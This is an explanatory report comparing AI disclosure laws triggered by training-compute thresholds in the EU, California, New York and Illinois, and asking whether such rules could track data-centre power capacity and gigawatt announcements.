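# AI disclosure rules based on training compute, and whether they can track data-centre power capacity

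## Training compute and data-centre power as measures of AI activity

Developers train an AI model by having computers process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training the largest models takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and lawmakers have used that number to decide which developers must disclose information about their work. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has a similar threshold of 10^25 operations.

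AI companies usually describe their growth in gigawatts of electrical power per site or contract, whereas disclosure laws based on training compute use the number of operations per model. For example, *AI #165*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, lists a deal in which Anthropic added 5 gigawatts from Amazon. The two measures are related because computation uses electricity, but converting between them requires assumptions about the chips, how long they run and what they run.

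### Operations, speed and power

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train one model. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the computation a task uses to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

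*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running one for a week yields about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a training run. The example assumes that the chip works at its theoretical maximum all week. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and the share of the maximum that a workload achieves is its utilisation. At an illustrative utilisation of 40 per cent, the same week yields about 7.5 × 10^19 operations.

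Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that xAI trained its Grok 4 model with roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do the same work. Developers finish in months because they use a computing cluster, a set of machines joined by fast networking to work on one task. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on a cluster of about 25,000 A100 chips.

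Developers run trained models to answer users, a process called inference. A single answer takes far less computation than training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Training-compute thresholds do not count inference.

A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy, rather than the total amount it uses. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Epoch AI calculates that the city of Seattle draws about one gigawatt on average over a year.

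Not all the electricity that enters a data centre reaches a computer. Facility power is everything the site can draw, including cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment, and even this covers more than AI chips: Epoch AI separates the chips from the servers that hold them, and the servers from the switches and management machines around them. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

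PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data-centre operators, reported an industry average of 1.52 for 2026 in *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Many older buildings raise that average, while large new facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower. On these figures, one gigawatt of facility power leaves about 660 megawatts for computing at an average site and about 770 at a site with a PUE of 1.3. If an announcement gives "one gigawatt" without specifying facility power or computing power, the power available for computing is therefore uncertain by a quarter or a third, even before accounting for differences between chips. Uptime's figure covers a whole year, but a site must be able to carry its cooling load on the hottest day, so Epoch AI bases its calculations on a data centre at peak operation.

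### A total for a model, a rate for a place

Training compute is a total for a particular model, finished or planned, and it stops growing when the training run ends. A data centre's power capacity remains available every day for whatever the operator or its tenants want to run.

Epoch AI estimates the planned computing capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, more than 250 times that of the cluster behind GPT-4. At that theoretical speed, the site would perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about 14 hours. But its operator could put months of capacity into one very large model, run many small experiments that each stay far below the threshold, or train nothing and serve customers. All of these could draw much the same power, so the site's power capacity does not show how many regulated models it will produce.

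How companies divide their computing is only partly public. According to reported figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. Research and training had a larger share in 2024, but most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Treating OpenAI's entire 2024 capacity as training compute for its released models would therefore have greatly overestimated the compute used to train them.

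Data-centre power capacity also cannot be inferred from reported training compute. A developer that reports 10^26 operations might have used a small cluster for a year or a huge one for a few days. The total also does not show where the training took place or what the machines did afterwards.

### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators needed a test that they could apply before a model reached the public. Training compute meets this need because, as Heim and Koessler explain, a developer can estimate it in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data. They add that the developer has commercial reasons to estimate it carefully, because a large run occupies tens of thousands of chips. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the usage without seeing the developer's data or code. Most other measures are available too late, since a developer can only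 measure a model's abilities once the model exists and can only count its users after release.

Another attraction of training compute was that it tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million. They admit that the rental price they use is optimistic, and the figures exclude staff and earlier experiments. A threshold at that level leaves out universities and most start-ups, so they don't need a special exemption. But Heim and Koessler also cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips, so a fixed threshold gradually covers less wealthy developers.

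The argument that training compute indicates risk has three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions; lower loss tends to come with greater capability; and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Researchers have measured the first link closely and call the resulting regularities scaling laws. The later links are looser, because abilities sometimes appear in jumps and risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that these imperfect correlations make training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They defend it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer testing, with the test results used to choose safeguards. They compare it with the EU's rule for online platforms, which imposes extra duties on platforms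 that reach 45 million monthly users, whether or not a given platform has done any harm.

That modest claim was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it has since become harder to defend. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, identifies a change in how developers train models as the main concern. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Developers now get large gains from later stages, where an additional operation can add much more capability than it would in pre-training.

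OpenAI's data, published in late 2026, support the same conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's chart of pre-training loss as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. If he is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those models came from sources other than better pre-training. The comparison is rough because the models do not all split text into the same units, which affects the measured loss. Still, it casts doubt on the argument's inference from loss to capability.

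The remaining case for using training compute is practical. Epoch AI still says that the amount is roughly settled before training starts, can be audited afterwards and can be compared between companies. It also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the companies that spend the most.

### Why the industry chose power

Companies that build data centres have trouble finding sites with enough electricity. Epoch AI projected that AI data centres in the United States would together need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of average American generation, a quarter of Japan's, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. Within the United States, the need for power leads companies to build in states such as Texas, where natural gas is plentiful and permits are easier to get. Distance from users matters much less, because a model takes far longer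 to generate an answer than the network takes to deliver it.

The Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) found that operators of data centres of all kinds still rank high costs as their greatest concern, with limited power and falling grid reliability among their other difficulties. But companies can buy chips more quickly than they can get a grid connection, so a company that has secured a gigawatt of power has capacity its rivals may have to wait for.

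Power is also a more stable measure of a site than computing speed, because operators replace the machines and keep the building. Each replacement changes the site's FLOP/s but can leave its electrical connection unchanged. A third of respondents to the Uptime Institute's *2026 Global Data Center Survey* (2026) refresh their servers every three years or less, while 18 per cent wait six years or more. The survey covers operators in general and does not report AI sites separately.

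Computing capacity can grow much faster than power capacity, as it appears to have done at OpenAI. The company has disclosed power capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a rise of between nine and ten times. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17 times over the same two years, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined maximum speed. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on the power disclosures, so the gap between the two growth rates reflects its assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using. Computing capacity almost certainly grew faster than power capacity, though, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

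Power is a useful measure for outsiders because, unlike with training compute, they can see physical signs of it. A large AI site needs rows of outdoor cooling equipment, and Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the IT power of individual sites.

### Which measure answers which question

A regulator might want to know which models are dangerous, who could soon build a dangerous model, or how much computing capacity a company controls. These questions need different evidence, although people often treat them as a single question about scale.

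Training compute is the relevant measure for judging how dangerous a particular model is, despite the weaknesses described above. Power capacity is close to useless for this purpose because a harmless model and a hazardous one can run on the same racks and draw the same power.

Whether someone could soon build such a model depends on the computing speed, in FLOP/s, that they can access for one task. A developer's past compute totals help only a little, because they describe runs it has already carried out or planned. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, paired its threshold for models with a separate reporting duty for clusters above a certain speed, as Heim and Koessler note. Power is a cruder measure than cluster speed, but it is often available earlier because the site has to exist before anyone can switch on the chips. The warning time varies a lot. Epoch AI gives about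 two years from groundbreaking to 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene, and a reported 122 days for xAI's first Colossus cluster.

Power capacity can mislead about training in two ways. The buildings at one site may not share a network, and Epoch AI's definition of an AI data centre does not require them to, so the site's full capacity may not be usable for training a single model. The organisation able to train there may also not be the one publicly identified with the site. However, measuring capacity by site includes computing that rules about frontier models would miss. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

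Total gigawatts across a company's sites and contracts come closest to measuring how much computing it controls, but only if "controls" is clearly defined. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. Google owns a very large stock of chips but shares it between its AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says the range is wide because it is uncertain how Google divides its chips, so better measurements of Google's data centres would not narrow it much.

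Interest has recently shifted from how much computing a company has to how the company uses it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that the public should be able to follow how AI laboratories allocate their computing. In November, a panel convened by California's governor recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Neither training compute nor data-centre power measures how much computing goes to this automation. Automated experiments may never lead to a model above a training-compute threshold, and they share buildings and electricity with the company's other computing.

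## How laws use training compute to trigger disclosure

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each require AI developers to disclose information once a model's training compute passes a threshold set by law. Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count towards the threshold, whether the developer's size matters, when the duty to disclose begins, what the report must contain, who receives it and the penalty for failing to file it.

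The three American laws share a template. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, but objected that the bill imposed duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the three laws look intentionally coordinated.

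| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement powers August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits January 2028 |
| Company-size test | None | Over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Same as California | Same as California |
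| Earliest filing | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing the model will meet it | Public report by the model's release | Large developers' disclosure statement | Large developers' disclosure statement |
| Government recipient | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; Attorney General |
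| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Must the developer report training compute? | Yes, to regulators | No | No | No |
| Must it report energy use? | Yes, to regulators | No | No | No |
| Must it report chip stocks, sites or power capacity? | No | No | No | No |

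### The threshold and its legal effect

The 10^26 figure matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The state laws use it to define frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general-purpose output and be adaptable to many different tasks. A system built only to predict protein structures would therefore fall outside the law, however much computing its developer used.

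The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, repeats these definitions almost word for word, as does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Law firms' accounts of the signed Illinois act agree with the engrossed version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the act closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same penalties and start dates.

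The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and it creates a presumption instead of a definition. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category, using criteria in an annex to the act. One criterion is the amount of training compute, which the Commission may infer from other measures such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. None of the state laws provides for using energy as evidence of training compute.

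The EU also places lighter duties on a larger class of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk tier. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines define this class using an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, images or video. A developer whose language model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train must notify the EU, but that model does not make it a frontier developer in any of the three states.

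The state threshold covers few models now but may soon cover many more. According to a comparison of the state laws on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the analysts are right, a rule that California's legislators aimed at the "very most advanced" systems will cover hundreds of models within five years of its passage, unless the legislature raises the threshold.

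By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because the developer and its cloud supplier hold the usage records. The department can only recommend changes, so making them would require a new statute. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer et al., 2026), lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the law's effect for years.

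Other governments have made their compute thresholds easier to change. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on systems above a training-compute threshold, which is set by presidential decree. This lets officials update the thresholds as the technology changes, but it gives developers less certainty when planning training runs a year or two ahead.

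### Which operations count

After a model's first long training run, its developer may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective body of data. The developer may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The state laws add the computing used in these stages to that of the original run, along with any used for "other material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

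Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage crosses the state threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. Counting the stages together matters more now that developers put so much effort into the later ones. It also means that a company can release a model below the threshold, keep training it, and have to file its first report when it releases the improved version.

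All three state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot escape the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. But the laws do not distinguish operations by precision, meaning the number of digits the chip carries in each calculation. An 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one, although chips can generally do more 8-bit multiplications each second. Two training runs of similar cost on the same hardware could therefore have quite different legal totals.

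The laws are less clear about synthetic data. Developers often have one model write text or work through problems, then train another model on the results. The EU act's recitals expressly include this work in cumulative training compute, but the state laws do not mention it. If a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to generate data and 7 × 10^25 to train on it, the total under the EU's method is 1.1 × 10^26. The wording of California's law supports two readings. The developer could argue that only the 7 × 10^25 belongs to "the original training run", which would leave the model below the threshold. A regulator could reply that the law covers computing *for* the training run, and that the developer generated the data for that purpose.

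It is also unclear whether compute used in failed runs and in experiments before a final run counts. The most natural reading of the state laws excludes it, because these runs are neither the original training of the released model nor modifications to it. New York's regulator could settle such questions by making rules to implement the act. The rulemaking power in California's law only lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's.

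### Models built on other models

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained, so lawmakers have to decide whether the compute used to train it counts towards those companies' own totals. The California and New York laws define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. If a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^23, the resulting model is a frontier model because the count includes the original run. The start-up is probably not a frontier developer, because it used only a tiny fraction of the total itself.

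The EU reached a similar result with an explicit threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Distillation is harder for a compute threshold to cover, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs and give it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version Hochul signed in December 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the rule would have covered models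 trained with about a fourteenth of the compute in the general threshold. The March amendments removed the rule, which weakened a law meant to track dangerous capabilities. New York now has the same threshold as California and no special rule for distilled models.

### Revenue and spending tests

A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. An AI laboratory inside a large technology group therefore counts as large from the start, even if it sells nothing itself.

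An independent laboratory can avoid being classed as a large frontier developer for longer. Even if it raises several billion dollars from investors and spends most of it on training, it remains an ordinary frontier developer until its sales pass $500 million, however much computing it uses. Revenue is easy to check and keeps small businesses out of the tier with heavier obligations, but it is a poor indicator of who can afford to train a powerful model.

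The original RAISE Act measured spending instead. A model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, and the developer's total compute spending on frontier models had to exceed $100 million. That approach would have caught the investor-funded laboratory, but at Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model at the compute threshold would have cost too little to be covered. The cost test would also have exempted progressively larger models as chips improved. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million goes from buying about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to about 2.9 × 10^26 over that period.

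The EU has no revenue test for its systemic-risk category, so a small company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has the same basic duties as Google. This makes the EU rule simpler but harder on newcomers.

### When the duty begins

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even though it hasn't yet used that many. New York uses the same language. The engrossed Illinois bill leaves out the reference to intention and covers a person who begins training a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the definition. This makes it less certain that a company in the first week of a very large run is already covered.

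Early status triggers whistleblower protections immediately, but the developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can evaluate the model does not count. A company can therefore finish a model well above 10^26, use it internally for a year and publish no transparency report about it.

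California and New York each require large frontier developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the regulator must agree to the change. The New York regulator's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

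A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but none of the three state laws defines that phrase. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. They therefore choose their own test, but can be penalised for not following it.

The EU's duty can begin much sooner. A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Companies plan their largest training runs in advance, so they may know this before training ends. Of the four laws, only the EU's requires a developer to notify a regulator about a particular model at that stage because of its estimated compute.

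### What developers report, and to whom

California requires every frontier developer to produce a short transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, forms of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. New York and Illinois require the same items, and Illinois also requires the large developers' summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

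The laws in all three states use training compute to decide who must file, but none requires the developer to disclose it. A reader who knows that a company published a report because of SB 53 can infer that training the model took more than 10^26 operations, but can't tell whether the total was 1.1 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^27. Readers may not be able to infer even that much, because a developer can comply by including the required information in a longer document, such as the model card it would have published anyway.

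Large developers must also publish their safety framework, which includes how they identify dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft and respond to incidents. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from any published document. If they do, they must describe the nature of the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York and Illinois also require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, includes this requirement in its timeline for the signed Illinois act. The statement identifies the company and its trading names, its headquarters and in-state offices, its major owners and three people the regulator can contact. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Both states will publish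 a list of the developers that have filed, so the public will be able to see which companies are above both the compute and revenue thresholds, but not by how much.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened its registration portal, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The responsible body is the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The National Law Review advises companies to prepare a memorandum recording their "computing assumptions" and their reasons for concluding that the act does or does not apply. This is sensible advice, but the act does not require anyone to write such a memorandum or send it to DIGIT.

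Among the states, Illinois comes closest to outside checking. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor examines whether the company followed the act's rules on frameworks and reports, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor might well ask to see the compute calculation. But the requirement applies only to companies that already count themselves as large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly put its total at 9 × 10^25 would not hire an auditor who might find the error.

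European regulators receive much more about the training run. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. Developers must also keep technical documentation of the computing resources used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation is not public, but the Commission is to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders should at least learn which models qualify.

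### Penalties

California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. Both also charge $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. These sums are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and under 2 per cent of the estimated cost of a single training run at the compute threshold. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be €300 million for a company with sales of €10 billion.

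In all three states, the civil penalties for missing reports apply only to large frontier developers. A company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model but has less than $500 million in revenue must still publish its transparency report and disclose safety incidents, though it faces no civil penalty under these provisions if it fails to do so.

The rules on false statements prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it and, for large developers, compliance with the safety framework. A false figure for training compute would break these rules only if it amounted to a statement on one of those subjects.

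It is still unclear how strictly the states will enforce these laws. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers.

### Chips, sites and power in the legal texts

None of the three state laws requires a developer to report how many chips it owns or rents, how fast its clusters are, where its data centres are, how much power they can draw or how much capacity it plans to add. The addresses in the New York and Illinois disclosure statements are for the company's headquarters and offices. A developer could double its computing capacity between two filings without having to report the increase.

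SB 53 covers computing infrastructure in a part of the law separate from the rules on developers' reports. It provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, and requires the consortium to survey California's existing public, private and non-profit cloud platforms. This requirement takes effect only if the state provides the money, and the law does not require private companies to supply figures for the survey.

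New York's regulator, DIGIT, has more room to ask for capacity information without new legislation. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a separate section lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Its examples are information after a safety incident, plans for sharing information and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office, and none of these is close to an inventory of chips. A developer could object that demanding cluster sizes or gigawatts went beyond the purpose of the act. DIGIT could answer that a company's computing capacity helps to show which frontier models it could train next. Illinois's bill has the same open-ended wording for its disclosure statement but no equivalent of New York's section on additional reports. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow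 Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that Hochul was looking for ways to build on the RAISE Act.

Of the figures these laws require, the EU's energy figure is the closest to the units of power that companies use when they announce data centres. It is a total for one model, but dividing it by the training time gives an average power. If a developer reported 48 gigawatt-hours for a training run of 100 days, or 2,400 hours, the average would be 20 megawatts. The AI Office could then estimate the size of the facility the run occupied, but it would learn nothing about the developer's other facilities or the capacity it has on order.

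Even this calculation depends on how the developer arrived at the energy figure. The act allows a developer that does not know its model's energy consumption to estimate it from the computing resources it used. An energy figure estimated this way cannot serve as an independent check on the compute figure, because it is just that figure converted to another unit.

### Federal bills and the June 2026 executive order

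The United States has no federal law requiring developers to report a model because of its training compute. Mondaq's comparison of the state laws concludes that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because their laws apply to any developer whose models are available to their residents. More states may join them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also names bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks.

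President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 directing federal officials to create a voluntary process through which developers can give the government access to models before wider release. The order contains no compute threshold and instead leaves the definition of a covered model to the director of the National Security Agency. An official can revise a definition faster than a legislature can, and can consider test results as well as compute. However, developers can't tell from the order alone whether their next model will qualify, which matters less while participation remains voluntary.

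Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to an account on Mondaq, the draft used the states' two figures, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce. Organisations licensed by that centre would have audited the developers. For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws regulating the development of AI models, including most of SB 53 and its counterparts.

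The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as H.R. 9925. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), which is based on the sponsors' summary, describes a threshold of more than 10^26 operations that the Department of Commerce could adjust by rule. The duties would increase with the developer's size, and only the very largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports. The main provisions in that summary concern safety frameworks, incidents and audits, much like those of the state laws, and do not address chips or electrical power.

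The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. If hers does, Trahan would have to reintroduce it, and the New York and Illinois laws will be in force by then.

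## What companies mean when they declare gigawatts

Because the disclosure laws do not cover power capacity, most public figures come from voluntary company announcements. A company can announce a gigawatt at almost any point between the first idea and a running data centre, as there is no standard for how far along the project must be. Declared capacity is whatever a company says it will build, buy or rent, while energised capacity has a working power connection and can run equipment now.

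Some companies have plans for ten gigawatts or more, but the largest AI data centre operating in November 2026 had about one gigawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

### From announcement to installed chips

A property developer that wants to build a one-gigawatt campus and rent it to an AI company may start with a press release giving the location, total capacity and opening year. At this point, only the developer knows what the capacity figure is based on. No general rule requires it to publish a figure, or to correct one if the project shrinks. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors, but an optimistic plan doesn't necessarily do so, especially if it includes the usual warnings.

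The developer might next pay a landowner for an option to buy the site by a certain date, and sign a letter of intent with the AI company. Such letters usually leave both sides free to walk away. A listed American company must report a material definitive agreement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days, but a non-binding letter does not count as one. Private companies generally have no such duty. The two parties may therefore be the only people who know how firmly they have committed to the gigawatt.

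Outsiders start to get documents when the developer applies for permits. According to Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), the data centre, the power plants that supply it and the transmission lines between them each need land-use and environmental permits. Air-quality permits, which data centres need because their backup diesel generators pollute, are often the most useful for estimating power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that they show the number and size of a site's generators. Operators often install enough backup for the site's peak load, though this is less true of the largest AI sites. Local governments decide which documents to put online, so availability varies by county.

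The developer must also file an interconnection request, an application to a utility or grid operator to connect the site. The utility then knows how many megawatts the developer wants and when. Grid operators often publish totals for the requests they receive, but usually without customers' names. A request costs little compared with a data centre and can secure a place in the queue, so developers have good reason to file before they are sure they will build.

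A firm power contract is much better evidence because it commits the utility to supply a certain amount of power and usually commits the customer to pay for it. A state regulator may review the contract, but the parties often keep its terms confidential. Some developers plan to generate their own power instead, at least until a grid connection is ready. Sightline Climate, a data company, found that a quarter of the 140 large projects due to open in 2026 had not disclosed how they would get their power (Latitude Media, 2026).

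Approvals can take longer than construction. According to Anthropic's report, utilities typically take four to six years to approve a new power plant's connection, and a transmission line takes more than ten years on average to complete. Anthropic was arguing for faster permits, but it took these figures from outside research. It expected a gigawatt-scale data centre to take up to two years to build. Most approvals must come before construction starts, although a site can open at partial capacity with some on-site generation while it waits for its full connection.

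Outsiders can follow construction more easily than any other stage, because satellites can photograph it. The developer normally energises one building at a time. The operator and the utility know how much power each building can draw, but local rules determine whether they must report it.

A building that has power may still have only half its chips. The operator and the chip supplier know how many chips have arrived, but neither generally has to publish the number. Some companies publish it voluntarily. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Abilene site, gave both the power capacity and the number of chips there in its 2024 impact report.

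### How much of it gets built

In February 2026, Sightline Climate found that companies planned to open at least 16 gigawatts of large data centres worldwide that year, nearly triple what they had built in 2025. Only five gigawatts were under construction. Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), although data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline expected delays at 30 to 50 per cent of the projects, compared with the 26 per cent it had found among those due in 2025.

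Delayed capacity may still be built, and forecasts about abandoned projects are less certain. According to an Uptime Institute study cited in TechRepublic's *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built*, half of the planned sites either won't be built or will take longer than many expect, which is a milder finding than the headline. Uptime analyst John O'Brien said that many proposals had moved quickly, while a similar number had made little progress or stalled. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that by June the research firm GlobalData rated only a small share of the projects announced in 2025 as highly likely to reach construction.

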